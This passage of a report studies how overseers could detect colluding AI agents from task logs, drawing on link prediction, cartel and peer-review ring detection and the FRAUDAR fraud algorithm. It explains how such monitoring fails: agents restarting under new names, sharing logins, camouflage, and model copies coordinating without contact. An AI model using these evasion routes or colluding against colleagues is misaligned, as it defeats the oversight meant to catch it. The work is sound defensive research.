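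Because of this bias, a predictor with a high score may mostly be picking out the busiest agents. Testing it on untied pairs matched by degree to the tied ones shows whether it has learned anything else. But the untied pairs in a real log aren't matched this way, so an overseer still needs to test the predictor on all of them to estimate how many false flags to expect.

The choice of metric also affects which method looks better. AUC compares a random true pair with a random false one, so it mostly reflects pairs that no investigator would look at. In Zhang and Zhao's results for wiki-Vote, a network with 7,066 nodes, a random walk with restart (essentially rooted PageRank) had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for resource allocation. But only 2% of its top predictions were correct, compared with 12% for resource allocation.

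Researchers have not settled on a replacement for AUC. *Inconsistency of evaluation metrics in link prediction* (2024) notes that the field has no agreed standard for choosing a metric. Kalyani and colleagues recommend measures based on precision when true pairs are rare, and *Quantifying discriminability of evaluation metrics in link prediction for real networks* (2024) describes criticism of AUC for tasks where only the top of the list matters. However, *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction* (2026) found that AUC and two alternatives showed consistent trends in its experiments. AUC may therefore be good enough for comparing some methods, but it doesn't show how many of an overseer's top 20 leads will be worth following.

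### Ties that someone has hidden

Overseers might also use link prediction to find contact that was never logged. Tests that delete ties at random are a poor measure of how well this would work, because people who hide ties choose which ones to hide.

Bingham (2026), in *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, tried to recover 84,172 ties between offshore companies and their real owners from the rest of the records in the Panama Papers and similar leaks. For the 20.6% of owners with no other recorded tie, every method that uses only the structure of the graph does exactly as well as a coin flip. Bingham proves that this is unavoidable, because such a method must give structurally identical nodes the same score.

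Predictions were better for owners with more recorded ties. The AUC was 0.56 for owners with one other tie, 0.67 for those with two or three, and 0.96 for those with more than 40. But about 94% of the hidden ties belonged to owners with three other ties or fewer. In the Pandora Papers, even well-connected owners were hard to match to the companies they secretly owned, because their recorded ties led to other companies.

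The full six-agent log has the same problem on a small scale. Swapping A with C, B with E, and D with F at the same time leaves the unweighted graph unchanged, and so does swapping only A with B. A method that uses only the unweighted ties therefore can't rank any of the four untied pairs above the others, so it couldn't single out A and F if they had a secret channel.

Agents in a large log have many more ties than the owners in the Pandora Papers, so few of the agents would be interchangeable. They could still resemble those owners if the scheduler chose all their recorded partners, because those partners may then reveal nothing about whom the agents contact outside the log.

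### What a forecast means for agents

In the corruption data, a tie means that two people appeared in the same scandal, so predicting a tie means predicting an accusation. Most ties in an agent log record ordinary work, so even a perfect forecast of who will work together next week would not help the overseer identify who is colluding.

Such forecasts will often be easy to make, because schedulers repeat pairings. *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction* (2022) introduced EdgeBank, a method that stores every past tie and predicts that it will recur. EdgeBank did well, partly because many ties do recur and partly because false pairs chosen at random have seldom met before. *Base3* (2025) describes a harder test whose false pairs had a tie earlier but don't have one now. *Where Does Neural Advantage Arise in Continuous-Time Dynamic Graph Prediction?* (2026) reviews later work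 and reports that simple combinations of repetition, recency and popularity still compete with neural networks.

If A and B are a ring, EdgeBank would predict after T1 that they will work together again, and they do in T2 and T4. It would not predict T5, which joins D and F. A high predicted score is therefore a bad reason to suspect a pair. A tie that a model of innocent work did not predict is a more useful signal.

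To look for such ties, the overseer needs a model that gives every pair an expected number of shared tasks, based on specialty, working hours and workload. In the earlier log of 1,000 agents in 20 specialties, two agents in the same specialty share 20 tasks on average. If the scheduler now occasionally borrows an agent from another specialty, two agents from different specialties might share 0.05 tasks on average. If these meetings are independent, the chance that such a pair shares four or more tasks is about one in four million. Among the 475,000 such pairs, the overseer would expect about 0.1 to share that many by chance.

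Four shared tasks would therefore be enough to flag a pair from different specialties, while a pair from the same specialty would need 38. An ordinary link predictor would instead rank the pairs from different specialties last.

This approach needs accurate probabilities, which a high AUC doesn't guarantee. AUC depends only on the order of the pairs, so a model could make every expected number ten times too small and still have the same AUC. In this example, if the true average between specialties were 0.1 instead of 0.05, about 1.8 innocent pairs would reach four shared tasks, 15 times as many as expected. The overseer should check the model on later tasks by grouping pairs with similar expected numbers and comparing each group's predicted total with the actual one.

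An unexpected tie can easily be innocent. D and F may have worked together because of an emergency or a new kind of job the company had just started. One large project that borrows agents from several specialties could create dozens of surprising pairs, so the overseer should look at the tasks behind the flags before counting them as separate evidence.

If the overseer refits the model every week on the latest log, two agents who begin colluding will look normal after a few weeks of working together. The overseer can avoid this by fitting the model once, on a period before the suspected collusion, but then every later reorganisation of the work will also produce flags. The overseer can update the model for changes the company itself made, such as a new specialty, without fitting it to the pairings that followed.

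## Agent identity, copies and shared models

The calculations so far assume that each name in the log refers to one lasting agent. This is mostly true in the corruption data, because a politician named in scandals 20 years apart is still one person. But an AI agent can run as many copies at once, restart under another name or switch models halfway through a job, so the overseer has to decide what counts as a node before drawing the graph.

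### What one node could be

There are at least five candidates:

- **The model** is the trained network, which may run thousands of agents.
- **The configured agent** is a model together with its instructions, tools and saved memory.
- **The running instance** is roughly one chat session. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, define it by a context window (the text the model is working from) and the user who started it.
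- **The account** is the login or access key that the agent uses.
- **The operator** is the person or company that runs the agent.

Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask which part of a chatbot could be an individual mind. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that hardware is a poor answer because several machines may handle different stages of one conversation. The model can also change partway through, for example when a system passes a hard question to a reasoning model.

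Each node in the graph should represent whatever carries an agreement from one task to the next, which an overseer can work out without deciding which candidate is a mind. If a colluding group depends on notes in a memory file, the node should be the configured agent. If a company told its agents to collude, the node should be the operator. The overseer usually won't know in advance which case applies, and may have to draw several graphs with different kinds of node.

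Whether the graph's nodes are instances or configured agents can determine whether there is any collusion to find, since collusion requires at least two agents. Suppose agent A leaves a note during T1 and reads it during T4. In a graph of instances, this is communication between two agents, but in a graph of configured agents, it is one agent using its memory. Similarly, an agent that starts ten subagents for a task adds 11 nodes and 55 ties to a graph of instances, although all 11 may be following one plan.

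### When A restarts after every task

Suppose A restarts under a new name after every task, so that the six-agent log lists A1 on T1, A2 on T2 and A3 on T4. The graph now has eight nodes and 13 ties, all with a weight of 1, and the strong tie between A and B has become three weak ones. B worked on three of the five tasks, so there is a 60% chance that B would be on A1's only task by chance alone. The p-value for A1 and B is therefore 0.6, compared with 0.1 for A and B when A kept one name.

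If all six agents restart under a new identity after every task, the log lists 14 agents with one task each, and the graph splits into five cliques. Treating each clique as a community gives a modularity of 0.78, compared with 0.10 for the original graph, even though each community is just the agents who worked on one task. Scores based on common partners also stop working, because agents who haven't worked together no longer have any partners in common.

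Less frequent restarts can also hide a ring. In the earlier log of 1,000 agents and 10,000 tasks, two agents who shared 20 tasks would be far above the threshold of ten. If every agent took a new name after each tenth of the log, it would do ten tasks under each name. The two agents would then share only two tasks under each pair of names, if their 20 shared tasks were spread evenly. In each tenth of the log, about 1,900 innocent pairs would also share at least two tasks, or about 19,000 over the whole log.

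Short-lived agents are common, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency NIST. Agents may also rename themselves, as they did thousands of times on a wiki in 2026.

### Grouping by configuration, operator or model

If A1, A2 and A3 all ran from the same configuration, the overseer can merge them and recover A exactly. But if a company runs 50 copies of that configuration at once, merging them creates one extremely busy node and hides any ring among the copies.

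Grouping agents more broadly, by operator or model, also restores repetition in the records. Suppose one company operates agents A and C, a second operates B, and a third operates D, E and F. Suppose also that A, C and E run on one model, and B, D and F run on another.

| One node is | Nodes | Tasks shared by A's node and B's node | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instance, with A restarting | 8 | 1 | 0.6 |
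| A configured agent | 6 | 3 | 0.1 |
| An operator | 3 | 3 | 0.4 |
| A model | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The operators of A and B share three tasks, as A and B did. But A's operator also runs C, so it took part in four of the five tasks, which makes the overlap less surprising. Flagging both companies would also implicate C, which worked with A and B only once and may have been their victim.

The graph of models is useless here because one model took part in every task, which made the overlap inevitable. Real logs would often have the same problem, since nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed rely on three model families.

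Grouping can also hide a tie completely. If one company operated both A and B, they would become a single node. Grouping by account is also risky, because NIST reports that people commonly let agents use their personal login details. Two agents that use one employee's login look like one user, and an agent that uses 20 employees' logins looks like 20 users.

An operator at least gives a court someone to hold responsible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats counting agents as a problem for liability law and proposes a new legal entity, the A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) explains that an A-corp would hold the computing resources its agents need, so courts could confiscate those resources. An A-corp would stay the same node in the graph however often its agents restarted,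 but the graph wouldn't show which of those agents had colluded.

### Identifiers and registries

An overseer can avoid choosing one level in advance by recording every instance and the links between instances. Chan and colleagues propose an identifier with one part for the system and another for the instance. They suggest these rules for deployers, the organisations that run AI systems for users:

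- An instance that a user reloads keeps its old ID.
- If a conversation splits into two branches, each branch gets a new ID with a link to their common ancestor.
- An instance built out of several others gets a new ID with links to its parts.
- A fine-tuned system (one with additional training) gets a new system ID with a link to the original.

If A1, A2 and A3 were reloads or branches of one instance, these rules would let the overseer connect them. But a user could break the link by copying the old conversation into a new session by hand. Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers could look for similar inputs from the same user, though they consider this more invasive.

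Someone could also use another agent's ID, which would add false ties to the graph. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations, and advise against using them as the only evidence in an investigation.

Proposals differ on how long an agent's identity should last. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends short-lived identities tied to a signature of the agent's current code and model. SpruceID, a company that sells identity software, argues for lasting identities tied to an organisation, with only the permissions expiring. Lasting identities are better for finding collusive groups, but short-lived ones could work nearly as well if the log kept the signatures, because the overseer could then group instances that had the same code and model.

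The same links could expose the people who use the agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that services could use identifiers to connect a person's activities across different parts of their life. Her example is an agent looking for a flight that suits its user's medical condition and gets them to a job interview without the employer finding out.

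Standards for identifying agents across companies were still at an early stage in late 2026. NIST published a concept paper on agent identity in February and received more than 600 formal responses, but its demonstration project was still only planned in November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Also in November, the Linux Foundation took on the Agent Name Service, which identifies agents through the internet's existing domain name system (3BL Media, 2026, *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service*). The contest among agent protocols, including those for identity, was a "land grab in progress" on 1 December, according to *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026).

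Some proposals would also identify the wrong thing for detecting collusion. IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft at one of the internet's main standards bodies, would tie identities to physical hardware such as a security chip, but one machine can run many agents, and one agent can move between machines.

A company that runs all its own agents can identify them without waiting for a common standard. NIST points out that existing protocols such as SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0 provide ways to identify agents and control their access. An overseer could therefore have good identifiers for the company's own agents but poor ones for the outside agents they work with.

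### Agreement without contact

An overseer can also make the opposite mistake of treating separate agents as a ring because they behave alike. This is especially likely when agents choose their own tasks. Suppose the 1,000 agents run on ten models, with 100 agents each, and the agents on each model all prefer the same 1,000 tasks. Two agents on the same model would then share ten tasks on average, and more than half of the 49,500 same-model pairs would reach the threshold of ten without any contact.

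Similar behaviour can also mislead an overseer who looks at what agents did. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

| Data | Models | Questions | Average agreement | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
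| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every one of the 60,726 pairs of models on the HuggingFace leaderboard agreed more often than the random baseline. These were ordinary test results, so contact between the models doesn't explain the agreement. A detector that treated this agreement as evidence of coordination would have flagged every pair.

The baseline underestimates how often unrelated models would agree, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and models would tend to choose those. Shared origins also matter. On the HuggingFace data, after adjusting for other features such as accuracy, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture.

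An overseer may not know which agents run on related models. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Using models from different developers doesn't remove the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, scored similarity as

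(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer another 1.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, the score is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

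Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions did not explain much of this trend.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked at forecasts instead of test questions. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If half the events happen, two forecasters whose guesses are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2 would have errors that correlate at 0.86.

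All three results come from models answering set questions. Agents have more ways to differ, since they use tools and take many steps. But many agents in one company may be copies of a single model, and those should be more alike than models from different developers.

### Comparing with agents that had no contact

An overseer can separate likeness from coordination by finding out how often similar agents behave the same way when they can't communicate. Suppose A and B review 50 faulty code changes. Each approves 30, and 27 of those are the same. If their decisions were independent, they would both approve 30 × 30 / 50 = 18 on average, so 27 looks suspicious. The overseer could check as follows:

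1. Recover the instructions and files that A and B had for each review, and remove anything that either agent wrote to the other.
2. Start 200 pairs of fresh copies with the same models, instructions and tools. Keep every copy in its own sandbox, with no shared memory.
3. Give each pair the same 50 reviews, and count how many faulty changes both copies approve.
4. Find the fraction of pairs that reach 27.

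If 80 of the 200 pairs reach 27, the similarity between A and B is enough to explain what they did. If only one pair does, A and B probably influenced each other. The overseer could test task choices in the same way, by offering isolated copies the same list of jobs and counting how often they choose the same ones.

Agents can influence each other without colluding. A may have honestly believed that the code was fine and persuaded B, whereas isolated copies couldn't persuade each other. The copies might also recognise the replay as a test and review more carefully than A and B did. Their overlap would then be too low, and ordinary similarity between A and B would look like coordination.

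A participation log doesn't contain the files needed for a replay, but the overseer could still use it to compare A and B's shared tasks with those of other pairs that run on the same two models. This comparison is weaker because those pairs may have been in contact too. If many of them were colluding, A and B would look normal.

Copies of one model might also coordinate without any contact, if each predicts what the others will do. Goel and colleagues mention that similarity between agents could lead to better cooperation but also to scheming. Isolated copies would make the same predictions, so the comparison would attribute the coordination to similarity. It wouldn't count as collusion under this report's definition, which requires contact, but it could do as much harm. Keeping the agents apart wouldn't help, so the overseer would have to change the model or use a mixture of models.

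## Ring detection in procurement, peer review and online fraud

Competition authorities, conference organisers and online platforms also search for rings, and their records resemble an agent log more closely than the corruption lists do. Most participants in these records are innocent, and the guilty ones can change their behaviour when they learn that someone is looking for them.

| Setting | Nodes | What makes a tie | How researchers knew the rings |
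|---|---|---|---|
| Public contracts | Firms | Bidding for the same contracts | Confessions and legal settlements |
| Peer review | Reviewers | Bidding to review another's papers | Planted the rings themselves |
| Online platforms | Accounts | Reviewing or following the same targets | Planted rings, platforms' own findings, checks by hand |

### Firms that bid together

Governments often buy goods by asking for sealed bids and accepting the lowest. Firms can defeat this by agreeing in advance which of them will win, a practice called bid-rigging. A group of firms that does this is a cartel. *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets* (Wachs and Kertész, 2019) cites estimates that cartels raise prices by 20–30% and that an active cartel has roughly a 10% chance of being discovered each year. At that rate, about a third of cartels would still be undiscovered after ten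 years.

Wachs and Kertész tie two firms if they bid for the same contract. The tie's weight is the number of contracts both firms bid for, divided by the number that at least one of them bid for. In the six-agent log, A and B would have a weight of 3/3 = 1, and A and C a weight of 1/4.

They then grow a group around each firm, using this score:

s_in / [(s_in + s_out)^1.5 × n^1.5]

Here s_in is the total weight of the ties inside the group, s_out is the weight of the ties that leave it, and n is the number of members. The procedure has three steps:

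1. Start with one firm.
2. Add whichever neighbour raises the score most.
3. Stop when no neighbour would raise it, then start again from another firm.

A firm can belong to several groups, and the penalty on n keeps the groups small. The score uses only a group's own ties, so unlike modularity, it doesn't merge small groups just because the surrounding market is large.

Two measures then describe each group:

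- **Coherence** is the geometric mean of the tie weights inside the group divided by their ordinary mean. It is 1 if all the ties are equally strong and lower if they are uneven.
- **Exclusivity** is s_in / (s_in + s_out), the share of the members' tie weight that stays inside the group.

Coherence measures how evenly firms interact but not how intensely, although Wachs and Kertész describe it as capturing both. Halving every weight, for example, leaves it unchanged.

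On the six-agent log, the procedure finds three groups:

| Group | Coherence | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0.40 |
| C, E, F | 1 | 0.43 |
| D, F | 1 | 0.22 |

C, E and F worked together on one task, yet they look slightly more suspicious than A and B, who did everything together. A and B score lower on exclusivity because each of their tasks had a third member. A cartel can be highly exclusive because its victim, the buyer, isn't a node in the graph, but agents that collude against a colleague on the same task can't be, because the colleague is a node. An overseer looking for such agents would do better to drop the exclusivity measure.

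Wachs and Kertész shuffled the bidders among the contracts, keeping the number of bids per firm and per contract the same. They flagged a real group as suspicious if both its measures exceeded the 80th percentile of the groups in the shuffled data.

A test of this procedure used bids to supply milk to schools in Ohio in the 1980s. In 1993, representatives of two dairies confessed to rigging bids around Cincinnati with a third dairy, which later settled. The procedure found 186 groups over ten years and flagged 31 of them. The cartel appeared as a group in every year, and the procedure flagged it in nine of the ten. The other 22 flags were among the 176 groups with no known collusion.

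The 90% hit rate therefore comes from a single cartel, observed ten times. About 29% of the flags were correct, although Wachs and Kertész note that some of the other 22 groups may have colluded without anyone finding out. Geography probably explains why some of these groups were flagged. Dairies bid to supply nearby schools, and shuffling the bids across the whole state removes that pattern, just as shuffling an agent log would remove the agents' specialties.

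Wachs and Kertész shuffled bids more carefully in their second data set, which covers nearly 150,000 public contracts in the country of Georgia from 2011 to 2016. They exchanged bids only within a product category, so a milk supplier never bid on software in the shuffled data. Georgia had no confirmed cartels in public procurement, so they instead checked whether the flagged groups showed other signs of collusion.

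| | Flagged groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid, as a share of the buyer's maximum | 0.938 | 0.914 |
| Variation in the group's prices | 0.098 | 0.117 |
| Variation among bids for one contract | 0.047 | 0.055 |
| Groups in which one member legally challenged another's win | 13.4% | 23.7% |

Variation here is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Cartels tend to keep prices stable because renegotiating them is costly, and their losing bids tend to be close to the winning one. All four differences point towards collusion, but they are modest. Prices differ by about half a standard deviation, and the difference in legal challenges is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes groups with as few as five or ten contracts to themselves. A specialised market with few suppliers could also have high, stable prices without collusion.

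They also simulated markets and found more collusion in coherent, exclusive groups. This adds little evidence, because the simulated firms were programmed to collude mainly with firms they kept meeting.

*Who won the contract?* used a similar method and found suspicious groups in 23 of 76 markets in Paraguay. That figure doesn't measure the method's accuracy, which depends on what investigators would find in those 23 markets.

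### Cartels whose members stay apart

A co-bidding graph works best for detecting cartels whose members submit sham bids against each other. Some cartels instead divide the market, so their members seldom bid on the same contracts.

De Leverano (2019) studied the two largest firms bidding for provincial road paving in Quebec between 2007 and 2015. Police began investigating collusion in the province's construction industry in October 2009. After that date, the two firms were more likely to bid in the same auction, and they submitted significantly lower bids when they did. Their tie in a co-bidding graph would therefore have been weaker while they were apparently colluding than after they stopped.

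Morselli and Ouellet, in *Network similarity and collusion* (2018), found a different pattern in the same province. They measured how much firms' bidding overlapped from 2002 to 2013, using the same ratio of shared to total contracts as Wachs and Kertész. Firms with more overlap had larger market shares, particularly in cities that cartels had targeted. Either too much or too little overlap can therefore be a sign of collusion.

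A cartel's tactics also depend on its share of the bidders. *Bid rigging in public procurement* reports that cartels use widespread participation by their members when those members make up most of the bidders, but tend to form temporary associations when they make up less than half. A single expected pattern of ties wouldn't fit both tactics.

A cartel may also keep outsiders away. *Bid rigging and entry deterrence* (Clark, Coviello and colleagues, 2016) found that when an investigation broke up a cartel in Montreal's asphalt market, more firms entered the market and bid, and prices fell. The firms that had stayed out would not appear in the earlier bids. *Collusion risk in corporate networks* (2024) therefore treats missing bidders as a possible sign of collusion.

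An agent log has the same gap if it lists only the agents that worked on each task. The overseer can fix this by also recording which agents were eligible and which ones declined. If a ring drove other agents away from certain tasks, the log would then show a run of refusals, although agents may also decline a task because they are busy or badly suited to it.

The Quebec studies suggest another test an overseer could use. Before the investigation, nobody could say how often two honest paving firms would have met, but the firms' behaviour afterwards provided a comparison. An overseer could likewise introduce closer checks on a known date and look for pairs of agents whose choices change sharply. This needs a comparison group, because honest agents may also respond to closer checks, and it works only for agents that can learn about the checks.

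### Reviewers who bid for each other's papers

Computer science conferences recruit many of their reviewers from the people who submit papers. Reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and the conference considers these bids when it assigns papers. In a collusion ring, reviewers bid for one another's papers and then recommend accepting them.

*On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested whether collusion rings could be detected from bids alone. In one of its graphs, a tie runs from one reviewer to another if the first reviewer bid on at least one of the second reviewer's papers. A group's density is the number of ties among its members divided by the number possible. Each tie has a direction, so a group of ten reviewers has 90 possible ties.

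There is no reliable data on how real colluders bid, so Jecmen and colleagues planted rings in two data sets. One contains real bids from AAMAS 2021, a conference on multi-agent systems, with 526 papers and 596 reviewers. The other contains artificial bids for 2,446 papers by 2,483 reviewers, designed to resemble a larger conference. The team chose reviewers at random, added bids between them until the group reached a set density, and then ran several detectors. They did this 50 times for each combination of group size and density.

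The measure of success was overlap, the number of reviewers in both the flagged group and the true ring divided by the number in at least one. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, no detector averaged more than 31%. A detector that flagged all ten along with 22 honest reviewers would get the same score.

Honest groups that look like rings can't fully explain this failure. Among the real AAMAS reviewers, no group of 8 to 12 had ties between all its members, yet every detector missed planted rings of that kind. The simplest detector, which looks for the set with the most ties per member, consistently returned far too many reviewers. TellTail, which compares the number of ties in a group with the number expected by chance, did much better on the AAMAS data, but only for larger rings.

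A search for the largest clique would probably have found the complete ring of ten, since the honest reviewers formed no clique of more than seven. The detectors in the study balance size against density more flexibly, which lets them look for incomplete rings but makes them more likely to miss small, complete ones. An overseer could run both kinds of search.

Jecmen and colleagues also measured what the undetected rings gained. They assigned three reviewers to each paper and at most six papers to each reviewer. In the AAMAS data, a ring of 16 that made 80% of its possible bids escaped reliable detection, and 30% of its papers went to at least one fellow member, compared with about 7% under purely random assignment. In that ring, 54% of the colluders had at least one paper reviewed by another member. In the artificial data, up to 24% of an undetected ring's papers went to a fellow member,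 and up to 35% of members benefited.

These figures measure colluders' access to papers rather than the papers' acceptance, which usually also depends on two other reviewers. They also come from rings whose members had no particular reason to be interested in each other's work. Real colluders often share a field, so an honest group in the same field might look much like them. Jecmen and colleagues suggest adding other data, such as how closely each paper matches a reviewer's past work. That would help detect colluders who bid outside their field, but would probably help less with colluders who share a field.

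Conferences can also limit collusion without identifying the colluders. In 2021, AAAI, a large AI conference, banned assignments in which two reviewers would review each other's papers. Another approach is to assign reviewers partly at random, though this makes them somewhat less well matched to the papers they review.

An overseer of agents has similar options. If the scheduler responds to a flag only by keeping two agents apart for a while, a false flag reduces efficiency somewhat but doesn't take an innocent agent out of service. A detector with many false flags is therefore more useful than it would be if each flag led to a suspension. Jecmen and colleagues likewise suggest that conferences could stop flagged reviewers from reviewing each other's papers, but they insist on a thorough manual investigation before any action against a suspected ring.

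### Accounts that act on the same targets

People who sell fake reviews and followers often control many accounts. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) links accounts that have reviewed the same apps to infer which ones belong to the same fraudster. Its algorithm splits the graph in two where the links crossing the split have the smallest total weight. If both parts are denser than the whole, and the whole is sparse enough, the algorithm attributes them to different people and tries to split each part again. Otherwise, it attributes all the accounts to one person.

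Such a group is more like one operator running many copies of an agent than like independent agents that have agreed to work together. Its members may also have very similar habits, which makes them easier to group. Information operations, in which accounts pose as unconnected members of the public, can be much harder to detect, as Silva and colleagues' uneven results showed.

*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm for detecting fraudsters who try to blend in. It uses a two-mode graph that links accounts to the things they act on, such as products they review or people they follow. Fake accounts must review their customers' products to earn their fee, which creates a dense block of links between those accounts and products. They can also review popular, unrelated products as camouflage.

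### How FRAUDAR scores a block

FRAUDAR gives each review a weight that depends on how many reviews the product has in total:

weight = 1 / log(d + 5)

Here d is the product's number of reviews, and the 5 prevents extreme weights when d is small. With natural logarithms, a review has a weight of 0.37 if the product has 10 reviews and 0.11 if it has 10,000. A popular product therefore doesn't look suspicious just because many accounts have reviewed it.

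A block's score is the total weight of the reviews inside it, divided by the total number of accounts and products in it. Dividing by this number stops the algorithm from preferring a block just because it contains more reviews. An analyst with other evidence can also give an account or a review extra weight.

FRAUDAR then runs the dense-subgraph search described earlier, but with weighted reviews instead of raw ties. At each stage it removes the account or product whose remaining reviews have the smallest total weight, then it returns the highest-scoring set from any stage.

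Removing a node changes the totals only for its neighbours, so the running time grows almost in proportion to the number of reviews. *Dupin* (2025) describes a faster system for this family of searches, developed with Grab, a Southeast Asian payment and food delivery company that needs to find fraudulent groups in billion-scale graphs within seconds.

Suppose 50 fake accounts all review the same 50 products, and each product also has 50 honest reviews. Every product then has 100 reviews, so each fake review has a weight of 0.215. The block's 2,500 fake reviews have a total weight of 537, and dividing by its 100 nodes gives a score of 5.4.

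Now suppose each fake account also reviews 50 bestsellers. Those reviews fall outside the block, so they add nothing to its total. They also don't change how many reviews the block's own products have, so the weights inside the block stay the same and the score is still 5.4.

This protection depends on weighting each review by its product. If FRAUDAR gave less weight to reviews from busy accounts, each extra review an account posted would reduce the weight of its fake reviews, and the block's score would fall. Exclusivity, as Wachs and Kertész define it, lacks this protection.

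### What the guarantee covers

The search never looks ahead when it removes a node, so FRAUDAR can miss the best block. Hooi and colleagues prove that the block it returns always scores at least half as much as the best one. Let the best score be g. The argument runs as follows:

1. In the best block, every node's reviews have a total weight of at least g. Otherwise, removing that node would raise the score.
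2. Consider the moment just before FRAUDAR removes its first node from the best block. The current set still contains the whole block, so that node's total is at least g.
3. FRAUDAR always removes the node with the smallest total, so every other node in the current set also has at least g.
4. Adding up the totals of all the nodes counts each review twice, once for its account and once for its product. The set's score is therefore at least g/2.
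5. FRAUDAR returns the best set it has seen, so its result scores at least g/2 as well.

The result also limits how much fraud can remain. If FRAUDAR's best score is s, no block anywhere scores more than 2s. A block of m accounts and n products can then contain at most

2(m + n) × s × log(m/λ + 5)

fake reviews, where λ is the smallest share of a fraudulent product's reviews that are fake. With 50 accounts, 50 products, λ = 0.5 and a best score of 1, the limit is about 930 out of a possible 2,500.

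If honest customers form a block that scores 3, the limit rises above 2,500, and the guarantee no longer rules anything out. Hooi and colleagues acknowledge that how hard fraud is to find depends mainly on the densest blocks of ordinary behaviour. The limit was strict on TripAdvisor data, where a block of 50 accounts and between 100 and 1,000 products would need a density below 2% to be sure of escaping detection.

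FRAUDAR's guarantee also covers only the score of the block it returns, so it could return a dense group of honest customers and still satisfy the theorem.

### FRAUDAR on planted and real fraud

Hooi and colleagues planted 200 fake accounts and 200 fraudulent products in a sample of Amazon reviews covering 2,000 users and 2,000 products. They tried four kinds of attack, three of them with camouflage. When the planted block's density was at least 4%, their method, FRAUDAR, had an F-measure (an average of precision and the share of fakes found) above 0.95 for all four. The competing method reached 0.9 only without camouflage and at densities above 6%.

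On a 2009 graph of Twitter with 41.7 million users, FRAUDAR returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of all possible ties between the two groups. To check this result, people labelled a random sample from the block and two control groups without knowing which group each account came from.

| | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Followers in the block | 57% |
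| Accounts they followed | 40% |
| Control accounts with similar numbers of followers | 25% |
| Control accounts chosen at random | 12% |

The block of Twitter accounts that FRAUDAR flagged clearly contained much more fraud than usual. But a quarter of comparable accounts also met the criteria, partly because accounts disappear for many reasons. Stronger evidence is that 41% of the sampled followers, and almost none of the controls, had tweets advertising two services that sold followers. Nobody knows how much of Twitter's fraud lay outside the block, so the test doesn't show what share FRAUDAR caught.

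FRAUDAR did much worse on small rings of reviewers. Jecmen and colleagues found that it worked very well on the AAMAS data for rings of at least 20 that made at least 80% of their possible bids, but failed entirely on a ring of 14 that made all of its possible bids. The difference in size probably matters a great deal, since the planted fraudsters in the Amazon test made up a large share of the users. Groups can also make themselves harder to find through community detection and related searches, and *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that FRAUDAR is susceptible to this too.

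### FRAUDAR on an agent log

An overseer could run FRAUDAR on a task log by treating agents as accounts and tasks as products. Extra innocent work wouldn't lower a ring's score, which is an advantage over measures that compare ties inside a group with ties outside it. But the score may be too low to expose the ring even without that extra work.

In the six-agent log, A, B and their three tasks score 0.58, while the whole log scores 0.62, so FRAUDAR would return everyone. The same problem occurs in a larger log with 1,000 agents, 10,000 tasks and ten agents per task. Each participation has a weight of 0.37, and the whole log scores 3.4. Five agents who share 20 tasks score only 1.5, and however many tasks they shared, they could not score more than five times 0.37, or about 1.8.

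Evidence of harm would make a collusive group easier to detect. Suppose human reviewers find serious faults in 200 of the 10,000 tasks, and the overseer runs FRAUDAR on those tasks alone. If the faults were unrelated to which agents were present, each agent would be on about two faulty tasks, and the densest part of the graph would score about 0.8. Five agents who were together on 20 of the faulty tasks would still score 1.5 and would now stand out.

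Fraud investigators similarly weight ties by transaction amount, which *Dupin* explains can highlight collusion such as coupon or rebate abuse. Competition authorities also examine the bids themselves. Idowu and colleagues describe screens based on the distribution and rotation of bids, some of which remain informative when not all bidders collude.

The faulty tasks could still mislead the overseer if a specialty handles unusually difficult work, because its agents will appear together on many faulty tasks without colluding. The overseer should compare these agents with others who did equally difficult work, or FRAUDAR will return the specialty instead of a ring.

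### What secrecy costs a ring

People who fix prices need to communicate, but every contact can become a witness. Baker and Faulkner studied this trade-off in 1993 by comparing three conspiracies among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s, which fixed the prices of switchgear, transformers and turbines. OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”* summarises their comparison.

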